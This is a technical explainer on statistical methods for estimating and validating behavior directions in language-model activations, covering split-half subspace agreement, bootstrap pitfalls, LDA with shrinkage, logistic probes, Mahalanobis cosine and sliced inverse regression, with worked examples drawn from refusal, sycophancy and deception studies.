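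Very strong components and extreme values can both inflate the shuffled eigenvalues. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (Jha, 2026) gives an example in which strengthening one of twelve components sixfold raised the largest singular values of the shuffled data. Jha's remedy is to replace each value with its rank within its column before running the analysis.

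Shuffling can also keep too many components. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) gives an example with one real component and noise whose variance differs between both rows and columns. Ordinary parallel analysis kept eleven components, while the paper's method kept one. This method flips the sign of each entry independently at random, which breaks up the correlations but leaves each entry's size in place, so a noisy row stays noisy. It also scrambles the column averages, so it can test uncentered differences directly. With 19 flipped copies, the chance of keeping any component when none exists is at most 5%, provided the noise is symmetric and independent between entries. When keeping too many components would be the worse mistake, Hong and colleagues suggest comparing every eigenvalue with the first eigenvalue of the copies instead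 of the one of the same rank.

Neither kind of scrambling solves the problem of correlated noise. In the example with 500 noisy dimensions, both would produce copies whose noise fills all 4,096 dimensions, with an edge near 30.5. Parallel analysis shows that the coordinates are more correlated than independent noise would make them, which is almost certainly true of activations. It can't show that new pairs would give the same component.

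### Comparing subspaces from separate halves

Split-half agreement addresses that question directly and needs no model of the noise. For several components at once, principal angles measure how closely the subspaces from the two halves agree. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to the first two, and so on. If the columns of B₁ and B₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values σ₁, …, σₖ of B₁ᵀB₂ are the cosines of the principal angles.

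Researchers often summarize them by the average squared cosine,

overlap = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²)/k,

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two random k-dimensional subspaces it averages k/d.

The researcher splits the pairs into halves, keeping all pairs on a topic together, runs the same PCA on each half and computes the angles between the two subspaces. The individual cosines are more informative than the overlap. Suppose δ has length 10 and each half has 100 pairs. The first uncentered component recurs with a cosine of 0.71, and all the others are noise:

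| k | Largest cosine | Other cosines | Overlap | Overlap divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | – | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 0.71 | Below 0.1 | 0.25 | 500 |
| 5 | 0.71 | Below 0.1 | 0.10 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.71 | Below 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 |

A ten-dimensional subspace with nine directions of pure noise still overlaps 20 times as much as random subspaces would, because the random baseline, k/d, is so small that one reproducible direction is enough to far exceed it. An overlap far above random is therefore very weak evidence that the other directions are reproducible. The individual cosines show that only one direction recurs.

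The value k/d is also too low as a baseline when the noise occupies fewer than d dimensions. If the noise fills 500 dimensions, unrelated noise components overlap by k/500, about eight times as much. A stricter baseline is the overlap between two subspaces, each spanned by k random weighted sums of the paired differences in one half of the data.

*False Discovery and Its Control in Low-Rank Estimation* (Taeb, Shah and Chandrasekaran, 2018) uses principal angles to define false discoveries for subspaces. The number of true discoveries is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between the estimated and true subspaces, and the number of false discoveries is the estimated subspace's dimension minus that sum. By this measure, five uncentered components from all 200 pairs of the running example contain 0.83 true discoveries and 4.17 false ones. The measure changes smoothly with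 the angles, so it doesn't require a cutoff for counting a direction as correct.

One selection method estimates a subspace on many subsamples and keeps directions that are close to most of the estimated subspaces. In experiments, it kept substantially fewer dimensions than cross-validation, with similar or better predictions. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) applies a similar idea to choosing variables, splitting the data into complementary halves to form its subsamples.

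A component can differ between the two halves without being noise, because 100 pairs may be too few to recover a component that all 200 would partly recover. A nuisance such as the answer letter also recurs in both halves, so agreement doesn't prove that a component tracks the behavior.

### Why bootstrap stability is weaker evidence

The bootstrap draws a new sample of n pairs from the original n, with replacement, and repeats the estimate. Two bootstrap samples share many pairs, so they also share much of their noise. If δ were zero, mean differences from two bootstrap samples of the running example would have a cosine of about 0.5, compared with a cosine near zero for those from separate halves.

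| Length of δ | Cosine between two bootstrap samples | Cosine between separate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

PCA has the same problem. Every bootstrap sample contains only the original n differences, so the components computed from it must lie in the span of those differences. The average overlap between k-dimensional subspaces from two bootstrap samples is therefore at least k/n, whatever the data. With 60 pairs and two components, this minimum is 0.033, while k/d is about 0.0005.

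Repeated pairs distort the eigenvalues as well. In the running example, the differences are nearly perpendicular when there is no signal, and a bootstrap draw usually repeats some pair four or five times. That pair alone produces an eigenvalue of roughly 80 to 100, compared with 30.5 in the original sample. The first bootstrap component is then close to whichever differences the draw repeated most.

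*The bootstrap, covariance matrices and PCA in moderate and high-dimensions* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) found similar failures with far more examples per dimension. In simulations with 1,000 examples of pure normal noise in 500 dimensions, the bootstrap estimated the variance of the largest eigenvalue at up to 60 times its true value. It became reliable only when the largest eigenvalue was far above the rest. *Rates of Bootstrap Approximation for Eigenvalues in High-Dimensional PCA* (Yao and Lopes, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, the bootstrap's error for the leading eigenvalues is on the order of the effective rank divided by √n, up to logarithmic factors. In the running example with equal noise, this ratio is 4,096/14, which is too large to guarantee anything. If one direction held half of the variance, the ratio would be about 2/14, and the bootstrap could work well.

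#### Bootstrap checks on two-dimensional behavior subspaces

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, represented refusal and sycophancy with two-dimensional subspaces in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For refusal, they generated 100 requests in each of five categories, such as copyright and deception, and used 60 per category to estimate the subspaces. They paired two versions of each request, one with an instruction to comply and one with an instruction to follow safety policy strictly.

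The five categories share a general contrast between refusing and complying, which would make their subspaces look alike. To remove this contrast, Sharma and colleagues pool the differences from all categories, run PCA and rank the components by how strongly their scores correlate with the model's decision margin. The margin is the log-probability of one answer, such as "REFUSE", minus that of the other. They subtract the top two components from the data, then run PCA on what remains in each category. The two components that explain the most variance form that category's subspace.

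PCA orders components by variance, whether or not they matter to the model's decision. Ranking them by their correlation with the margin addresses this, but components can also correlate with the margin by chance. When dimensions outnumber pairs, the scores along all the components can together reproduce any list of margins exactly, so the squared correlations always add up to 1. In the running example, the best of 199 centered components would reach a correlation of about 0.2 with a margin unrelated to the activations. Computing the correlations on held-out pairs avoids selecting components for these chance correlations.

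The number of components they subtracted affected their results, including whether categories with more similar subspaces influence each other more. In Llama 3 8B, the correlation between subspace overlap and influence was 0.54 after subtracting one shared component, 0.43 after two and 0.02 after four.

Sharma and colleagues checked stability by bootstrapping the training set in three of the models. Average overlap was 0.69 in Llama 3 8B, 0.40 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.33 in Mistral 7B, roughly 700 to 1,500 times chance. They conclude that the subspaces are stable even though individual components may rotate within them. The overlaps are well above the floor of 0.033 that resampling 60 pairs produces, so something in these subspaces recurs. But a subspace made up of one perfectly reproducible direction and one arbitrary direction would have an overlap of 0.5, or about 1,000 times chance. Only Llama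 exceeds that figure, and its overlap would probably be lower between separate halves of the training set, because bootstrap samples share noise. The evidence for a second reproducible direction is therefore weak. Measuring the individual principal angles between separate halves would be a better test.

### Testing components by their effect on behavior

None of these methods can tell whether a component matters to the model. For that, the researcher has to intervene:

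1. Set aside test prompts, and choose the layer and steering strengths on different ones.
2. Steer with the first component, then with the first two, and so on.
3. Repeat each test with the newest component replaced by random directions of the same length.
4. Keep the component if it improves the result more than nearly all of the random directions do.

Equal length avoids the problem that affected Im and Li's comparison, but the total length also needs care. If a researcher combines five perpendicular components at equal strength and holds the total length constant, each gets only 45% of the length a single component would have had.

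Random directions in the full space are also a weak baseline, because activations vary little along most of them. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, intervening on a learned subspace changed the decision margin 147 to 319 times as much as intervening on a random one. A subspace that captured only differences in topic might also do far better than a random one. Random combinations of the paired differences would be a fairer control, since they lie in the directions where the data vary.

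Besides steering, researchers can test a subspace by removing it from the activations, as both Sharma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do.

#### One to five dimensions for refusal

Wang and colleagues call a behavior t-dimensional if control improves with every added dimension up to t and then levels off. They used PCA, SVD and K-means on 200 pairs to build subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. To test steering, they added the directions while the models answered 50 harmless queries, three times each. They counted a response as a success if it was a coherent refusal.

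For refusal triggered by safety training, one dimension was almost enough to reach the best steering score in both models. All three methods gave reliable control in Qwen, but in Llama the researchers report effective control only for K-means and SVD, which keep the mean difference. The PCA they used removes it by centering the data.

K-means also has an advantage as the number of dimensions grows. Each of its directions is the average of one cluster of paired differences, so every direction contains some of the overall mean difference. Adding clusters makes each average noisier, whereas a later principal component can capture something other than the signal.

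The results were different for refusal in general, where the model declines a harmless request because an instruction tells it to refuse everything. Each pair consisted of the same query with a refusing response and with a cooperative one. In Llama, control with K-means directions largely stopped improving after three dimensions. In both models, even five dimensions didn't meet the researchers' full standard, which requires a subspace to both induce and suppress the behavior. They infer that general refusal has a much richer geometry than refusal triggered by safety training.

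Five components may have failed for reasons other than being too few. Wang and colleagues took activations from the last token, after the refusal or the cooperative answer was complete. Those activations may reflect what the model has just written more than what makes it refuse, in which case no number of components would help. Some of the five could also be noise, since the researchers did not test whether the components recur in new pairs. The result shows that these subspaces were insufficient, but not that the behavior needs more than five dimensions.

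The leveling off after one dimension is also measured imprecisely. With 50 queries and a success rate of 90%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and a second component has little room to show an improvement.

#### More side effects at higher ranks

Sharma and colleagues compared subspaces of one, two and three dimensions in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. They intervened on the subspace for one refusal category and measured how much the decision margin changed for that category and for the other four. For these interventions, they used subspaces computed without first subtracting the shared components.

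| Dimensions | Average change in the same category | Average change in other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

The researchers chose two dimensions as a compromise. Adding the second dimension doubled the effect on the intended category but tripled the effect on the others. Adding a third didn't increase the intended effect and made the side effects worse. One dimension was the most selective choice, although its effect was weaker. The comparison covers a single layer of a single model, so the best number could easily differ for other layers or models.

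#### A second axis that hardly affects the output

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) steers models toward several traits at once, such as empathy and humor, using two axes per trait. The first axis is the mean difference. The second is the first principal component of the centered paired differences, made perpendicular to the mean difference.

They estimated the second axis from 10, 50 or 150 pairs in Qwen2.5 7B, and the better estimates did not improve steering. Another model rated the trait in the outputs from 0 to 10. The average score for steering one conversational tone was 6.88 with 10 pairs, 6.89 with 50 and 6.84 with 150. Scores for steering two or three traits at a time changed by no more than 0.1. The largest change was for single personality traits, where the score fell from 3.74 with 10 pairs to 3.33 with 150.

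ORBIT's design explains much of this stability. The mean difference alone determines which tokens the method changes and which way it turns their activations. The second axis helps define the plane of rotation. ORBIT points all of the activation that lies in this plane along the target, so the second axis mostly affects how much of the activation it turns. The axis also has a small role in an optional extra push. Ten pairs are far too few to estimate a principal component in thousands of dimensions unless it is extremely strong, so the axis may well have been mostly noise in that condition. The experiment shows that the method works even with a poor second axis. Replacing the axis with a random direction, or leaving it out, would show whether the method needs one at all.

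### Noise or irrelevant variation

An extra component that doesn't improve steering could be sampling noise, or it could be a real pattern in the activations, such as topic or sentence length, that has no effect on the behavior. The steering result is the same in both cases. More pairs may eventually replace a noise component with a real one, but they will only make the estimate of an irrelevant pattern more precise.

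Combining split-half agreement with a behavioral test separates the two:

| Recurs in separate halves? | Beats matched random directions? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A real component that matters to the behavior |
| Yes | No | Real variation that doesn't affect the behavior |
| No | No | Noise, or a component too weak for this number of pairs |
| No | Yes | An inaccurate direction that contains some real signal |

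In Wang and colleagues' experiment on refusal triggered by safety training, irrelevant variation seems the more likely explanation for at least some of the extra components. The pairs joined unrelated requests, so their differences include large variation in topic and wording, which PCA would reliably find. In ORBIT, noise better explains the second axis when it comes from ten pairs. With 150 pairs, the axis could be real and still have little effect because the method barely uses it.

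The third dimension in Sharma and colleagues' comparison had clear effects, but on the wrong categories. A random direction would have changed almost nothing, which suggests that this dimension reflects real variation shared between categories, as the researchers propose. It could still be noise, however. A noise component estimated from real data is a combination of the paired differences, so unlike a random direction, it tends toward the directions in which activations vary most, and intervening on those can disturb many behaviors at once.

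Collecting more pairs can help decide the unclear cases. A real component with ℓ = 6 has a split-half agreement near zero with 200 pairs, about 0.33 with 1,000 and 0.70 with 4,000. A component that is only noise stays near the chance level of 0.016 at any number of pairs.

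## Linear discriminant analysis and logistic probes

A probe along the mean difference δ can detect a behavior poorly even when the researcher knows δ exactly. If δ overlaps with something unrelated that varies a lot between texts, such as length, the probe picks up that variation too. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this using the within-class covariance Σ_W, which describes how activations vary among texts with the same label. LDA gives one direction for two classes and can give several for more than two.

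### The direction that separates two classes best

A probe w works well if the average scores of the two classes are far apart compared with the spread of scores within each class. Measured in standard deviations, the separation is

s(w) = w·δ / √(wᵀΣ_W w).

To find the best w, first rescale the activations by Σ_W^(−1/2), so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction. The shift between the classes becomes Σ_W^(−1/2)δ, and with equal noise the best probe points straight along it. Expressing this probe in the original coordinates multiplies it by Σ_W^(−1/2) again, which gives the LDA direction

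w = Σ_W⁻¹δ.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) gives the textbook relation between s and AUROC. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, AUROC equals Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The LDA direction maximizes s, so under this assumption it also has the highest AUROC of any linear probe.

If Σ_W = diag(9, 1) and δ = (3, 1), the noise has a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second, so the class means differ by one standard deviation along each axis.

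| Estimator | Direction | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (3, 1) | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| LDA | (1/3, 1) | 1.41 | 0.84 |

The mean difference puts most of its weight on the first axis because the shift is larger there, so it also picks up most of the noise. With LDA, both axes contribute equally to the score. The cosine between the mean-difference and LDA directions is only 0.60.

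The mean difference δ and the LDA direction coincide when δ lies along a principal axis of the noise, which is always true if the noise is equal in all directions. If the largest noise variance is κ times the smallest, the mean difference achieves at least 2√κ/(1 + κ) of the best separation, by Kantorovich's inequality. This lower bound is 60% for κ = 9 and about 20% for κ = 100.

With contrast pairs, it is easy to use the wrong covariance. A detector scores single texts, so it needs the within-class covariance Σ_W, not the covariance Σ of the paired differences. If the texts in a pair have a correlation of 0.99 along the first axis, perhaps because they share a topic, and none along the second, the paired differences might have variance 0.18 along the first axis and 2 along the second. In this example, Σ⁻¹δ points almost entirely along the first axis, and its AUROC on new texts is 0.76,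 lower than that of the plain mean difference δ.

### Inverting a noisy covariance matrix

LDA needs Σ_W⁻¹, but a few hundred texts are too few to estimate it directly. In this section, n is the total number of individual texts across both classes, so 200 texts per class give n = 400. Their within-class sample covariance has rank at most n − 2 = 398. In 4,096 dimensions, it therefore has zero variance along at least 3,698 orthogonal directions and cannot be inverted.

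The sample covariance matrix has an inverse once there are more texts than dimensions, but that inverse can still be very inaccurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are twice as many texts as dimensions, so the ratio of dimensions to texts is c = 0.5. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.91. Inverting them gives some directions 34 times the weight of others by chance. At c = 0.9 the ratio is over 1,400. The directions with the smallest sample variance get the most weight, and their variance is the most underestimated.

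According to random matrix theory, if activations are normally distributed and c is below 1, estimating the covariance instead of knowing it multiplies LDA's separation on new texts by √(1 − c), whatever Σ_W is. This factor is 0.71 at c = 0.5 and approaches zero as c approaches 1. In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference reached 78% of the best separation. If it also reached 78% in 4,096 dimensions, unregularized LDA would need about 10,500 texts before it separated the classes better than the mean difference, ignoring errors in the class averages.

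In a classical 2004 result, Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina proved that the worst-case error of one version of LDA approaches 50%, the same as guessing, if the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of examples. This version uses the pseudo-inverse of the sample covariance matrix, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores all other directions. The proof assumes two normal classes that share a covariance matrix whose eigenvalues stay within fixed bounds.

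Bickel and Levina compared LDA with a cruder rule that uses the variance of each coordinate but ignores all correlations. Its worst-case error approaches

Φ(−z√K/(1 + K)),

where z is the smallest separation that the best rule could achieve and K is the largest allowed ratio between eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. For z = 4 and K = 9 this is 11.5%, while a rule that knew the true covariance would have an error of 2.3%. The guarantee requires class averages simple enough to estimate accurately, and more examples than the logarithm of the number of dimensions by a growing factor. The result concerns the worst case and the pseudo-inverse, so it does not rule out LDA with a regularized covariance.

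### Shrinkage and the ridge family

The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to every eigenvalue before inverting. This gives the ridge family of directions

w(λ) = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹δ.

At λ = 0 this is LDA. As λ grows, the differences between eigenvalues matter less and the direction approaches the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example:

| λ | Cosine with the mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
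| 0 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.78 |

These values are for a known Σ_W, where λ = 0 is best. When Σ_W is estimated, a larger λ reduces noise but also reduces the possible gain.

A few hundred texts can still be enough for a large gain, because LDA often needs to correct for only a few strong directions. In the earlier example of a dominant nuisance direction, the variance was 2,048 along the nuisance and 0.5 in every other direction, and 200 pairs were enough to estimate the nuisance accurately. If the variances stay the same but δ, with length 10, now has a cosine of 0.2 with the nuisance, the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.78. Removing the nuisance direction from the probe raises the AUROC to practically 1. Setting λ = 50 nearly removes that direction and leaves the others almost equally weighted.

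Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage chooses the amount of regularization from the data. It replaces the sample covariance Σ̂_W with

(1 − α)Σ̂_W + α(tr(Σ̂_W)/d)I,

which gives the same direction as a ridge with λ = (α/(1 − α)) × tr(Σ̂_W)/d. The formula for α minimizes the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. Shen and Dong (2025), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization*, point out that this does not directly optimize classification.

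Suppose half of the 4,096 dimensions have variance 9 and half have variance 1. With 400 texts, α is about 0.94 and λ is about 80, so the result is close to the mean difference. In the example with the strong nuisance, α is only about 0.012, because the nuisance dominates the matrix and heavy shrinkage would badly distort its variance. This small α also leaves the small eigenvalues almost unregularized. Nonlinear shrinkage, a later method by Ledoit and Wolf, avoids this compromise by adjusting each eigenvalue separately.

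Shen and Dong instead learn the inverse covariance by gradient descent. They model it as a matrix of rank at most 20, either alone or added to a multiple of the identity. Their method won 17 of 20 simulated comparisons against methods that included Ledoit–Wolf LDA and logistic regression.

#### The limit of no regularization

When Σ̂_W is singular, the sample has no within-class variance in some directions. The ridge multiplies the part of the mean difference in those directions by 1/λ, so as λ approaches zero, this part dominates and the discriminant direction converges to it. This limit differs from the pseudo-inverse solution.

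Along this limiting direction, all training texts with the behavior have the same score, and all those without it share a different score. Statisticians call this data piling. It also happens with random labels, so perfect separation on the training texts is not evidence that the direction captures the behavior.

The pseudo-inverse keeps only the directions in which the sample varies. When noise is equal in all directions, the mean difference is the best choice, and it is easy to calculate how much separation each alternative loses. The table gives each alternative's separation on new texts as a fraction of the separation the estimated mean difference achieves.

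| c = d/n | Pseudo-inverse | Limit as λ → 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

For c above 1, the formulas are √(c − 1)/c for the pseudo-inverse and √(1 − 1/c) for the limiting direction. At c = 10, the training texts vary in only a tenth of the directions. The limiting direction discards the part of the mean difference in that tenth, which does little harm, while the pseudo-inverse keeps only that part. Both do badly when the numbers of texts and dimensions are about equal, so collecting more texts can temporarily make an unregularized probe worse.

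### Logistic regression

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the log-odds that an activation h shows the behavior are (Σ_W⁻¹δ)·h plus a constant. Logistic regression fits a linear formula for the log-odds directly, without estimating a covariance matrix. With unlimited data of this kind, it gives the same direction as LDA. LDA makes better use of limited data when these assumptions hold, but logistic regression is more flexible if they fail.

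With more dimensions than texts, some linear probe can almost always separate the training classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Logistic regression then has no finite solution, because making w longer always improves the fit. Software normally adds a penalty on the squared length of w. With a very strong penalty and equally large classes, the direction approaches the mean difference, as it does for the ridge family. As the penalty approaches zero, the direction approaches the max-margin classifier, which maximizes the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training texts.

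The max-margin classifier can differ greatly from LDA. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the max-margin classifier favors directions in which the activations vary a lot, because a short weight vector w can produce a large margin there. LDA gives such directions less weight.

Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction before fitting the probe. If there are more dimensions than examples and the classes are the same size, the max-margin classifier on whitened data gives every training example the same margin. Its direction is then the data-piling direction, which is the λ → 0 limit of the ridge family. Without whitening, the max-margin classifier has this direction only if all the training examples are equally far from the boundary.

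#### Whitening and misleading features

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three benchmarks in which a feature unrelated to the task usually matches the correct label. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear in front of water. They trained an image model or BERT, a text model, on the task, then fitted logistic probes to its final layer. Their main measure was accuracy on the group the probes classified least accurately, such as water birds on land.

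Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing. It also helped significantly on a hair-color task where hair color correlated with gender. It made no significant difference on a language task where negation words were the misleading feature. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that the task may require using it. Whitening would help a behavior probe only if the misleading feature has high variance.

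These results used nonlinear shrinkage. A simulation tested whitening without it on 1,000 examples with one useful feature, one misleading feature and a varying number of noise dimensions. The misleading feature matched the label 90% of the time in training and 50% in testing. Whitening with the raw sample covariance performed poorly when there were about as many noise dimensions as examples, which is the dip at c = 1 in the table above. It performed much better with fewer or more noise dimensions. On the three real benchmarks, however, the difference between raw and shrunk whitening was not statistically significant.

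### Detection on easy and hard concepts

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared the mean difference, LDA and logistic regression on 17 concepts, including urgency, causation and deception, in six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each concept had 250 contrast pairs. For each concept and model, Henry fitted all three estimators to the same 400 texts at the same layer and tested them on the other 100. Both texts of a pair always went into the same set, because training on a near-copy of a test text could inflate a probe's score. The activations had 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, so c, the ratio of dimensions to training texts, was between 5 and 6.4.

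| Estimator | Average AUROC | Gain in 54 easy cases | Gain in 22 hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.965 | – | – |
| LDA | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Logistic regression | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.119 |

The gains are relative to the mean difference. Cases are easy if the mean difference had an AUROC of at least 0.99 and hard if its AUROC was below 0.95. The hard cases make up about a fifth of the 102 combinations but account for nearly four fifths of logistic regression's total gain. Henry sorted the cases by scores on the same 100 test texts used to measure the gains, so mean-difference scores that were low by chance may slightly inflate the gain in the hard group.

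Most of the hard cases involved threat severity, causation, authorization or deception. For the first three, logistic regression did at least as well as its overall average, so the activations contained the information but the mean difference did not capture it. A strong nuisance overlapping with δ would produce this result. For deception, both estimators did worse than usual, with an AUROC of 0.880 for the mean difference and 0.976 for logistic regression. Henry suspects that the labels are the problem. Human raters judged only about 63% of the deception examples valid, partly because the texts meant to lack deception often expressed its opposite.

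In the same models, Henry also compared the mean difference with uncentered PCA of the paired differences. The mean difference scored only 0.007 AUROC higher at one choice of layer and 0.0045 higher at another, but its average advantage was 0.139 where the two directions had a cosine below 0.90. The overall gap was about the same with 10 training pairs as with 200, which suggests that PCA was mostly finding a different direction, not just a noisier version of the same one.

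Probes can work even when the mean difference is hard to estimate, as with the Yoruba sentiment data. In Gemma 2 2B, which was not one of the six models, mean differences from separate halves of the pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.76, compared with about 0.97 in seven other models. Probes trained on one half still had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999 on the other. Removing the estimated mean difference from Gemma's activations left the AUROC almost unchanged, while doing the same in GPT-2 lowered it from 0.995 to 0.64.

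### Harmful prompts and the cost of a raw inverse

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) detect harmful prompts by tracking each prompt's score across a model's layers. They estimate a separate LDA direction at each layer from last-token activations, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. They summarize the scores in seven numbers, including the final score and the first layer with a high score, and pass these to a small neural network. To compare directions, they keep the rest of the system unchanged and measure F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100.

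| Direction at each layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, raw inverse | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| LDA, variances only | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| LDA, fixed ridge | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 |
| LDA, Ledoit–Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage beat the mean difference by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Random directions also scored high, which shows how much the rest of the system can extract from 32 layers, so the comparison may understate the difference between the directions. Correcting only for the variance of each coordinate was slightly worse than not correcting at all, so the benefit of LDA in these models seems to come from the correlations between coordinates.

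The raw inverse scored 25 to 27 points lower than Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and did worse than random directions. Sampling noise alone probably does not explain this. The full training set had more than 10,000 texts, and the models have 4,096 dimensions, so the factor √(1 − c) is at least 0.77. Numerical errors are a plausible cause, since they can become severe when a matrix has extremely unequal eigenvalues.

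With 100 training examples, F1 was 52.1 for the raw inverse, 79.6 for Ledoit–Wolf and 81.7 for the fixed ridge. Mohammad and Bayazıt recommend Ledoit–Wolf, especially when data are scarce, but the ridge did better in their test. A researcher with few examples should therefore compare several values of λ on held-out texts.

They also compared classifiers using only the last layer. In four models, the LDA direction gave F1 scores 0.2 to 1.9 points higher than logistic regression did.

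Mohammad and Bayazıt report cosines above 0.97 between LDA directions from five random training splits as evidence that the directions are stable. Each split used 80% of the data, so the splits overlap enough that even mean differences of pure noise would have a cosine of about 0.8.

### Different weights, similar scores

Two probes can have a low cosine and still give nearly the same scores, as with the preference directions trained on separate groups of users. Suppose activations have variance 1 along one axis and 0.0001 along another. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.32, but their scores have a correlation above 0.999 because activations vary so little along the second axis. Training data constrain the weights on a low-variance axis very weakly. This may be one reason logistic probes in the three-language sentiment study agreed less between halves than mean differences did,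 while still classifying well.

Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣ_T v / √(uᵀΣ_T u × vᵀΣ_T v).

Σ_T is the covariance of the pooled activations, which equals Σ_W + δδᵀ/4 for classes of equal size. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the pooled texts. In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference and the LDA direction have an ordinary cosine of 0.60 and a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.84.

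Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine to predict how well a probe trained on one data set would work on another. They trained logistic probes on ten truthfulness data sets, six gender data sets and eight general language benchmarks, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. For each target data set, they used half of the texts to train a reference probe and estimate Σ_T. They then compared each probe's similarity to the reference with its AUROC on the other half. In each of eight combinations of model, layer and subject, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC, while a fit on the ordinary cosine explained between 6% and 72%.

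The theory explains why the relationship is so simple. Let z be the best possible separation, √(δᵀΣ_W⁻¹δ). The Mahalanobis cosine between the LDA direction and a probe with separation s is

(s/z) × √[(1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4)],

which approaches s/√(4 + s²) when z is large. AUROC is Φ(s/√2). Both level off as s grows, at similar enough rates that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Its slope near an AUROC of 0.5 is about 0.56.

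The prediction depends on a good reference probe. When Ying and colleagues used the target's mean difference as the reference, the share of variation explained fell from 98% to 79% on the main truthfulness data. The prediction also requires the correlations between coordinates. Using only the variance of each coordinate lowered the share explained from 94% to 0.2% on the general language benchmarks.

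The formula also assumes classes of similar size and a large z. Ying and colleagues estimate z at more than 20 in every data set. But for the 70-billion-parameter model, they had fewer training texts than dimensions (8,192), which greatly inflates such estimates. The accurate predictions on held-out texts are stronger evidence for the method than these values of z.

A high Mahalanobis cosine means that two probes give similar scores on a particular data set. They may still have different effects when used for steering, because steering adds the whole vector to the activations, including the parts that barely affect the scores.

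## Sliced inverse regression for graded labels

The probes compared so far learn from yes/no labels, but many behaviors come in degrees. A reply can give in to the user completely, partly or not at all, so a judge might score it from 1 to 5. Sliced inverse regression (SIR), which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991, learns from such scores. It can also return several directions, whereas two-class LDA returns only one.

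### The central subspace

Suppose the score y depends on the activation h only through k projections and some noise:

y = f(β₁·h, …, βₖ·h, ε).

The function f can have any shape, and k is much smaller than d. Given the k projections, the rest of h does not help predict y. A subspace with this property is called a dimension reduction subspace. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026) explain in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Inverse Conditional Mean or Variance Independence* that, under mild conditions, the intersection of all such subspaces also has the property. This intersection, called the central subspace, is the smallest subspace that contains everything in the activation that helps predict the score, including any confounds that do so.

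The central subspace covers the whole distribution of the score. If judges agree about blunt replies but disagree about polite ones, politeness is in the central subspace even if it has no effect on the average score. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (2023) studies the central mean subspace, which predicts only the average and can be smaller. For a yes/no label, the two subspaces are the same because the probability of "yes" determines the whole distribution.

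### The algorithm and its linearity condition

Predicting a score from 4,096 coordinates at once is hard. SIR reverses the problem and estimates how the average activation changes with the score:

1. Subtract the overall average from every activation and multiply by Σ_T^(−1/2), where Σ_T is the covariance of all the activations together. The standardized activations z have variance 1 in every direction.
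2. Sort the texts by score and cut them into H slices of about equal size.
3. Average z within each slice to get the slice means m₁, …, m_H.
4. Compute M = p₁m₁m₁ᵀ + … + p_H m_H m_Hᵀ, where p_h is the share of texts in slice h, and take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
5. Multiply each eigenvector by Σ_T^(−1/2) to get a direction for the original activations.

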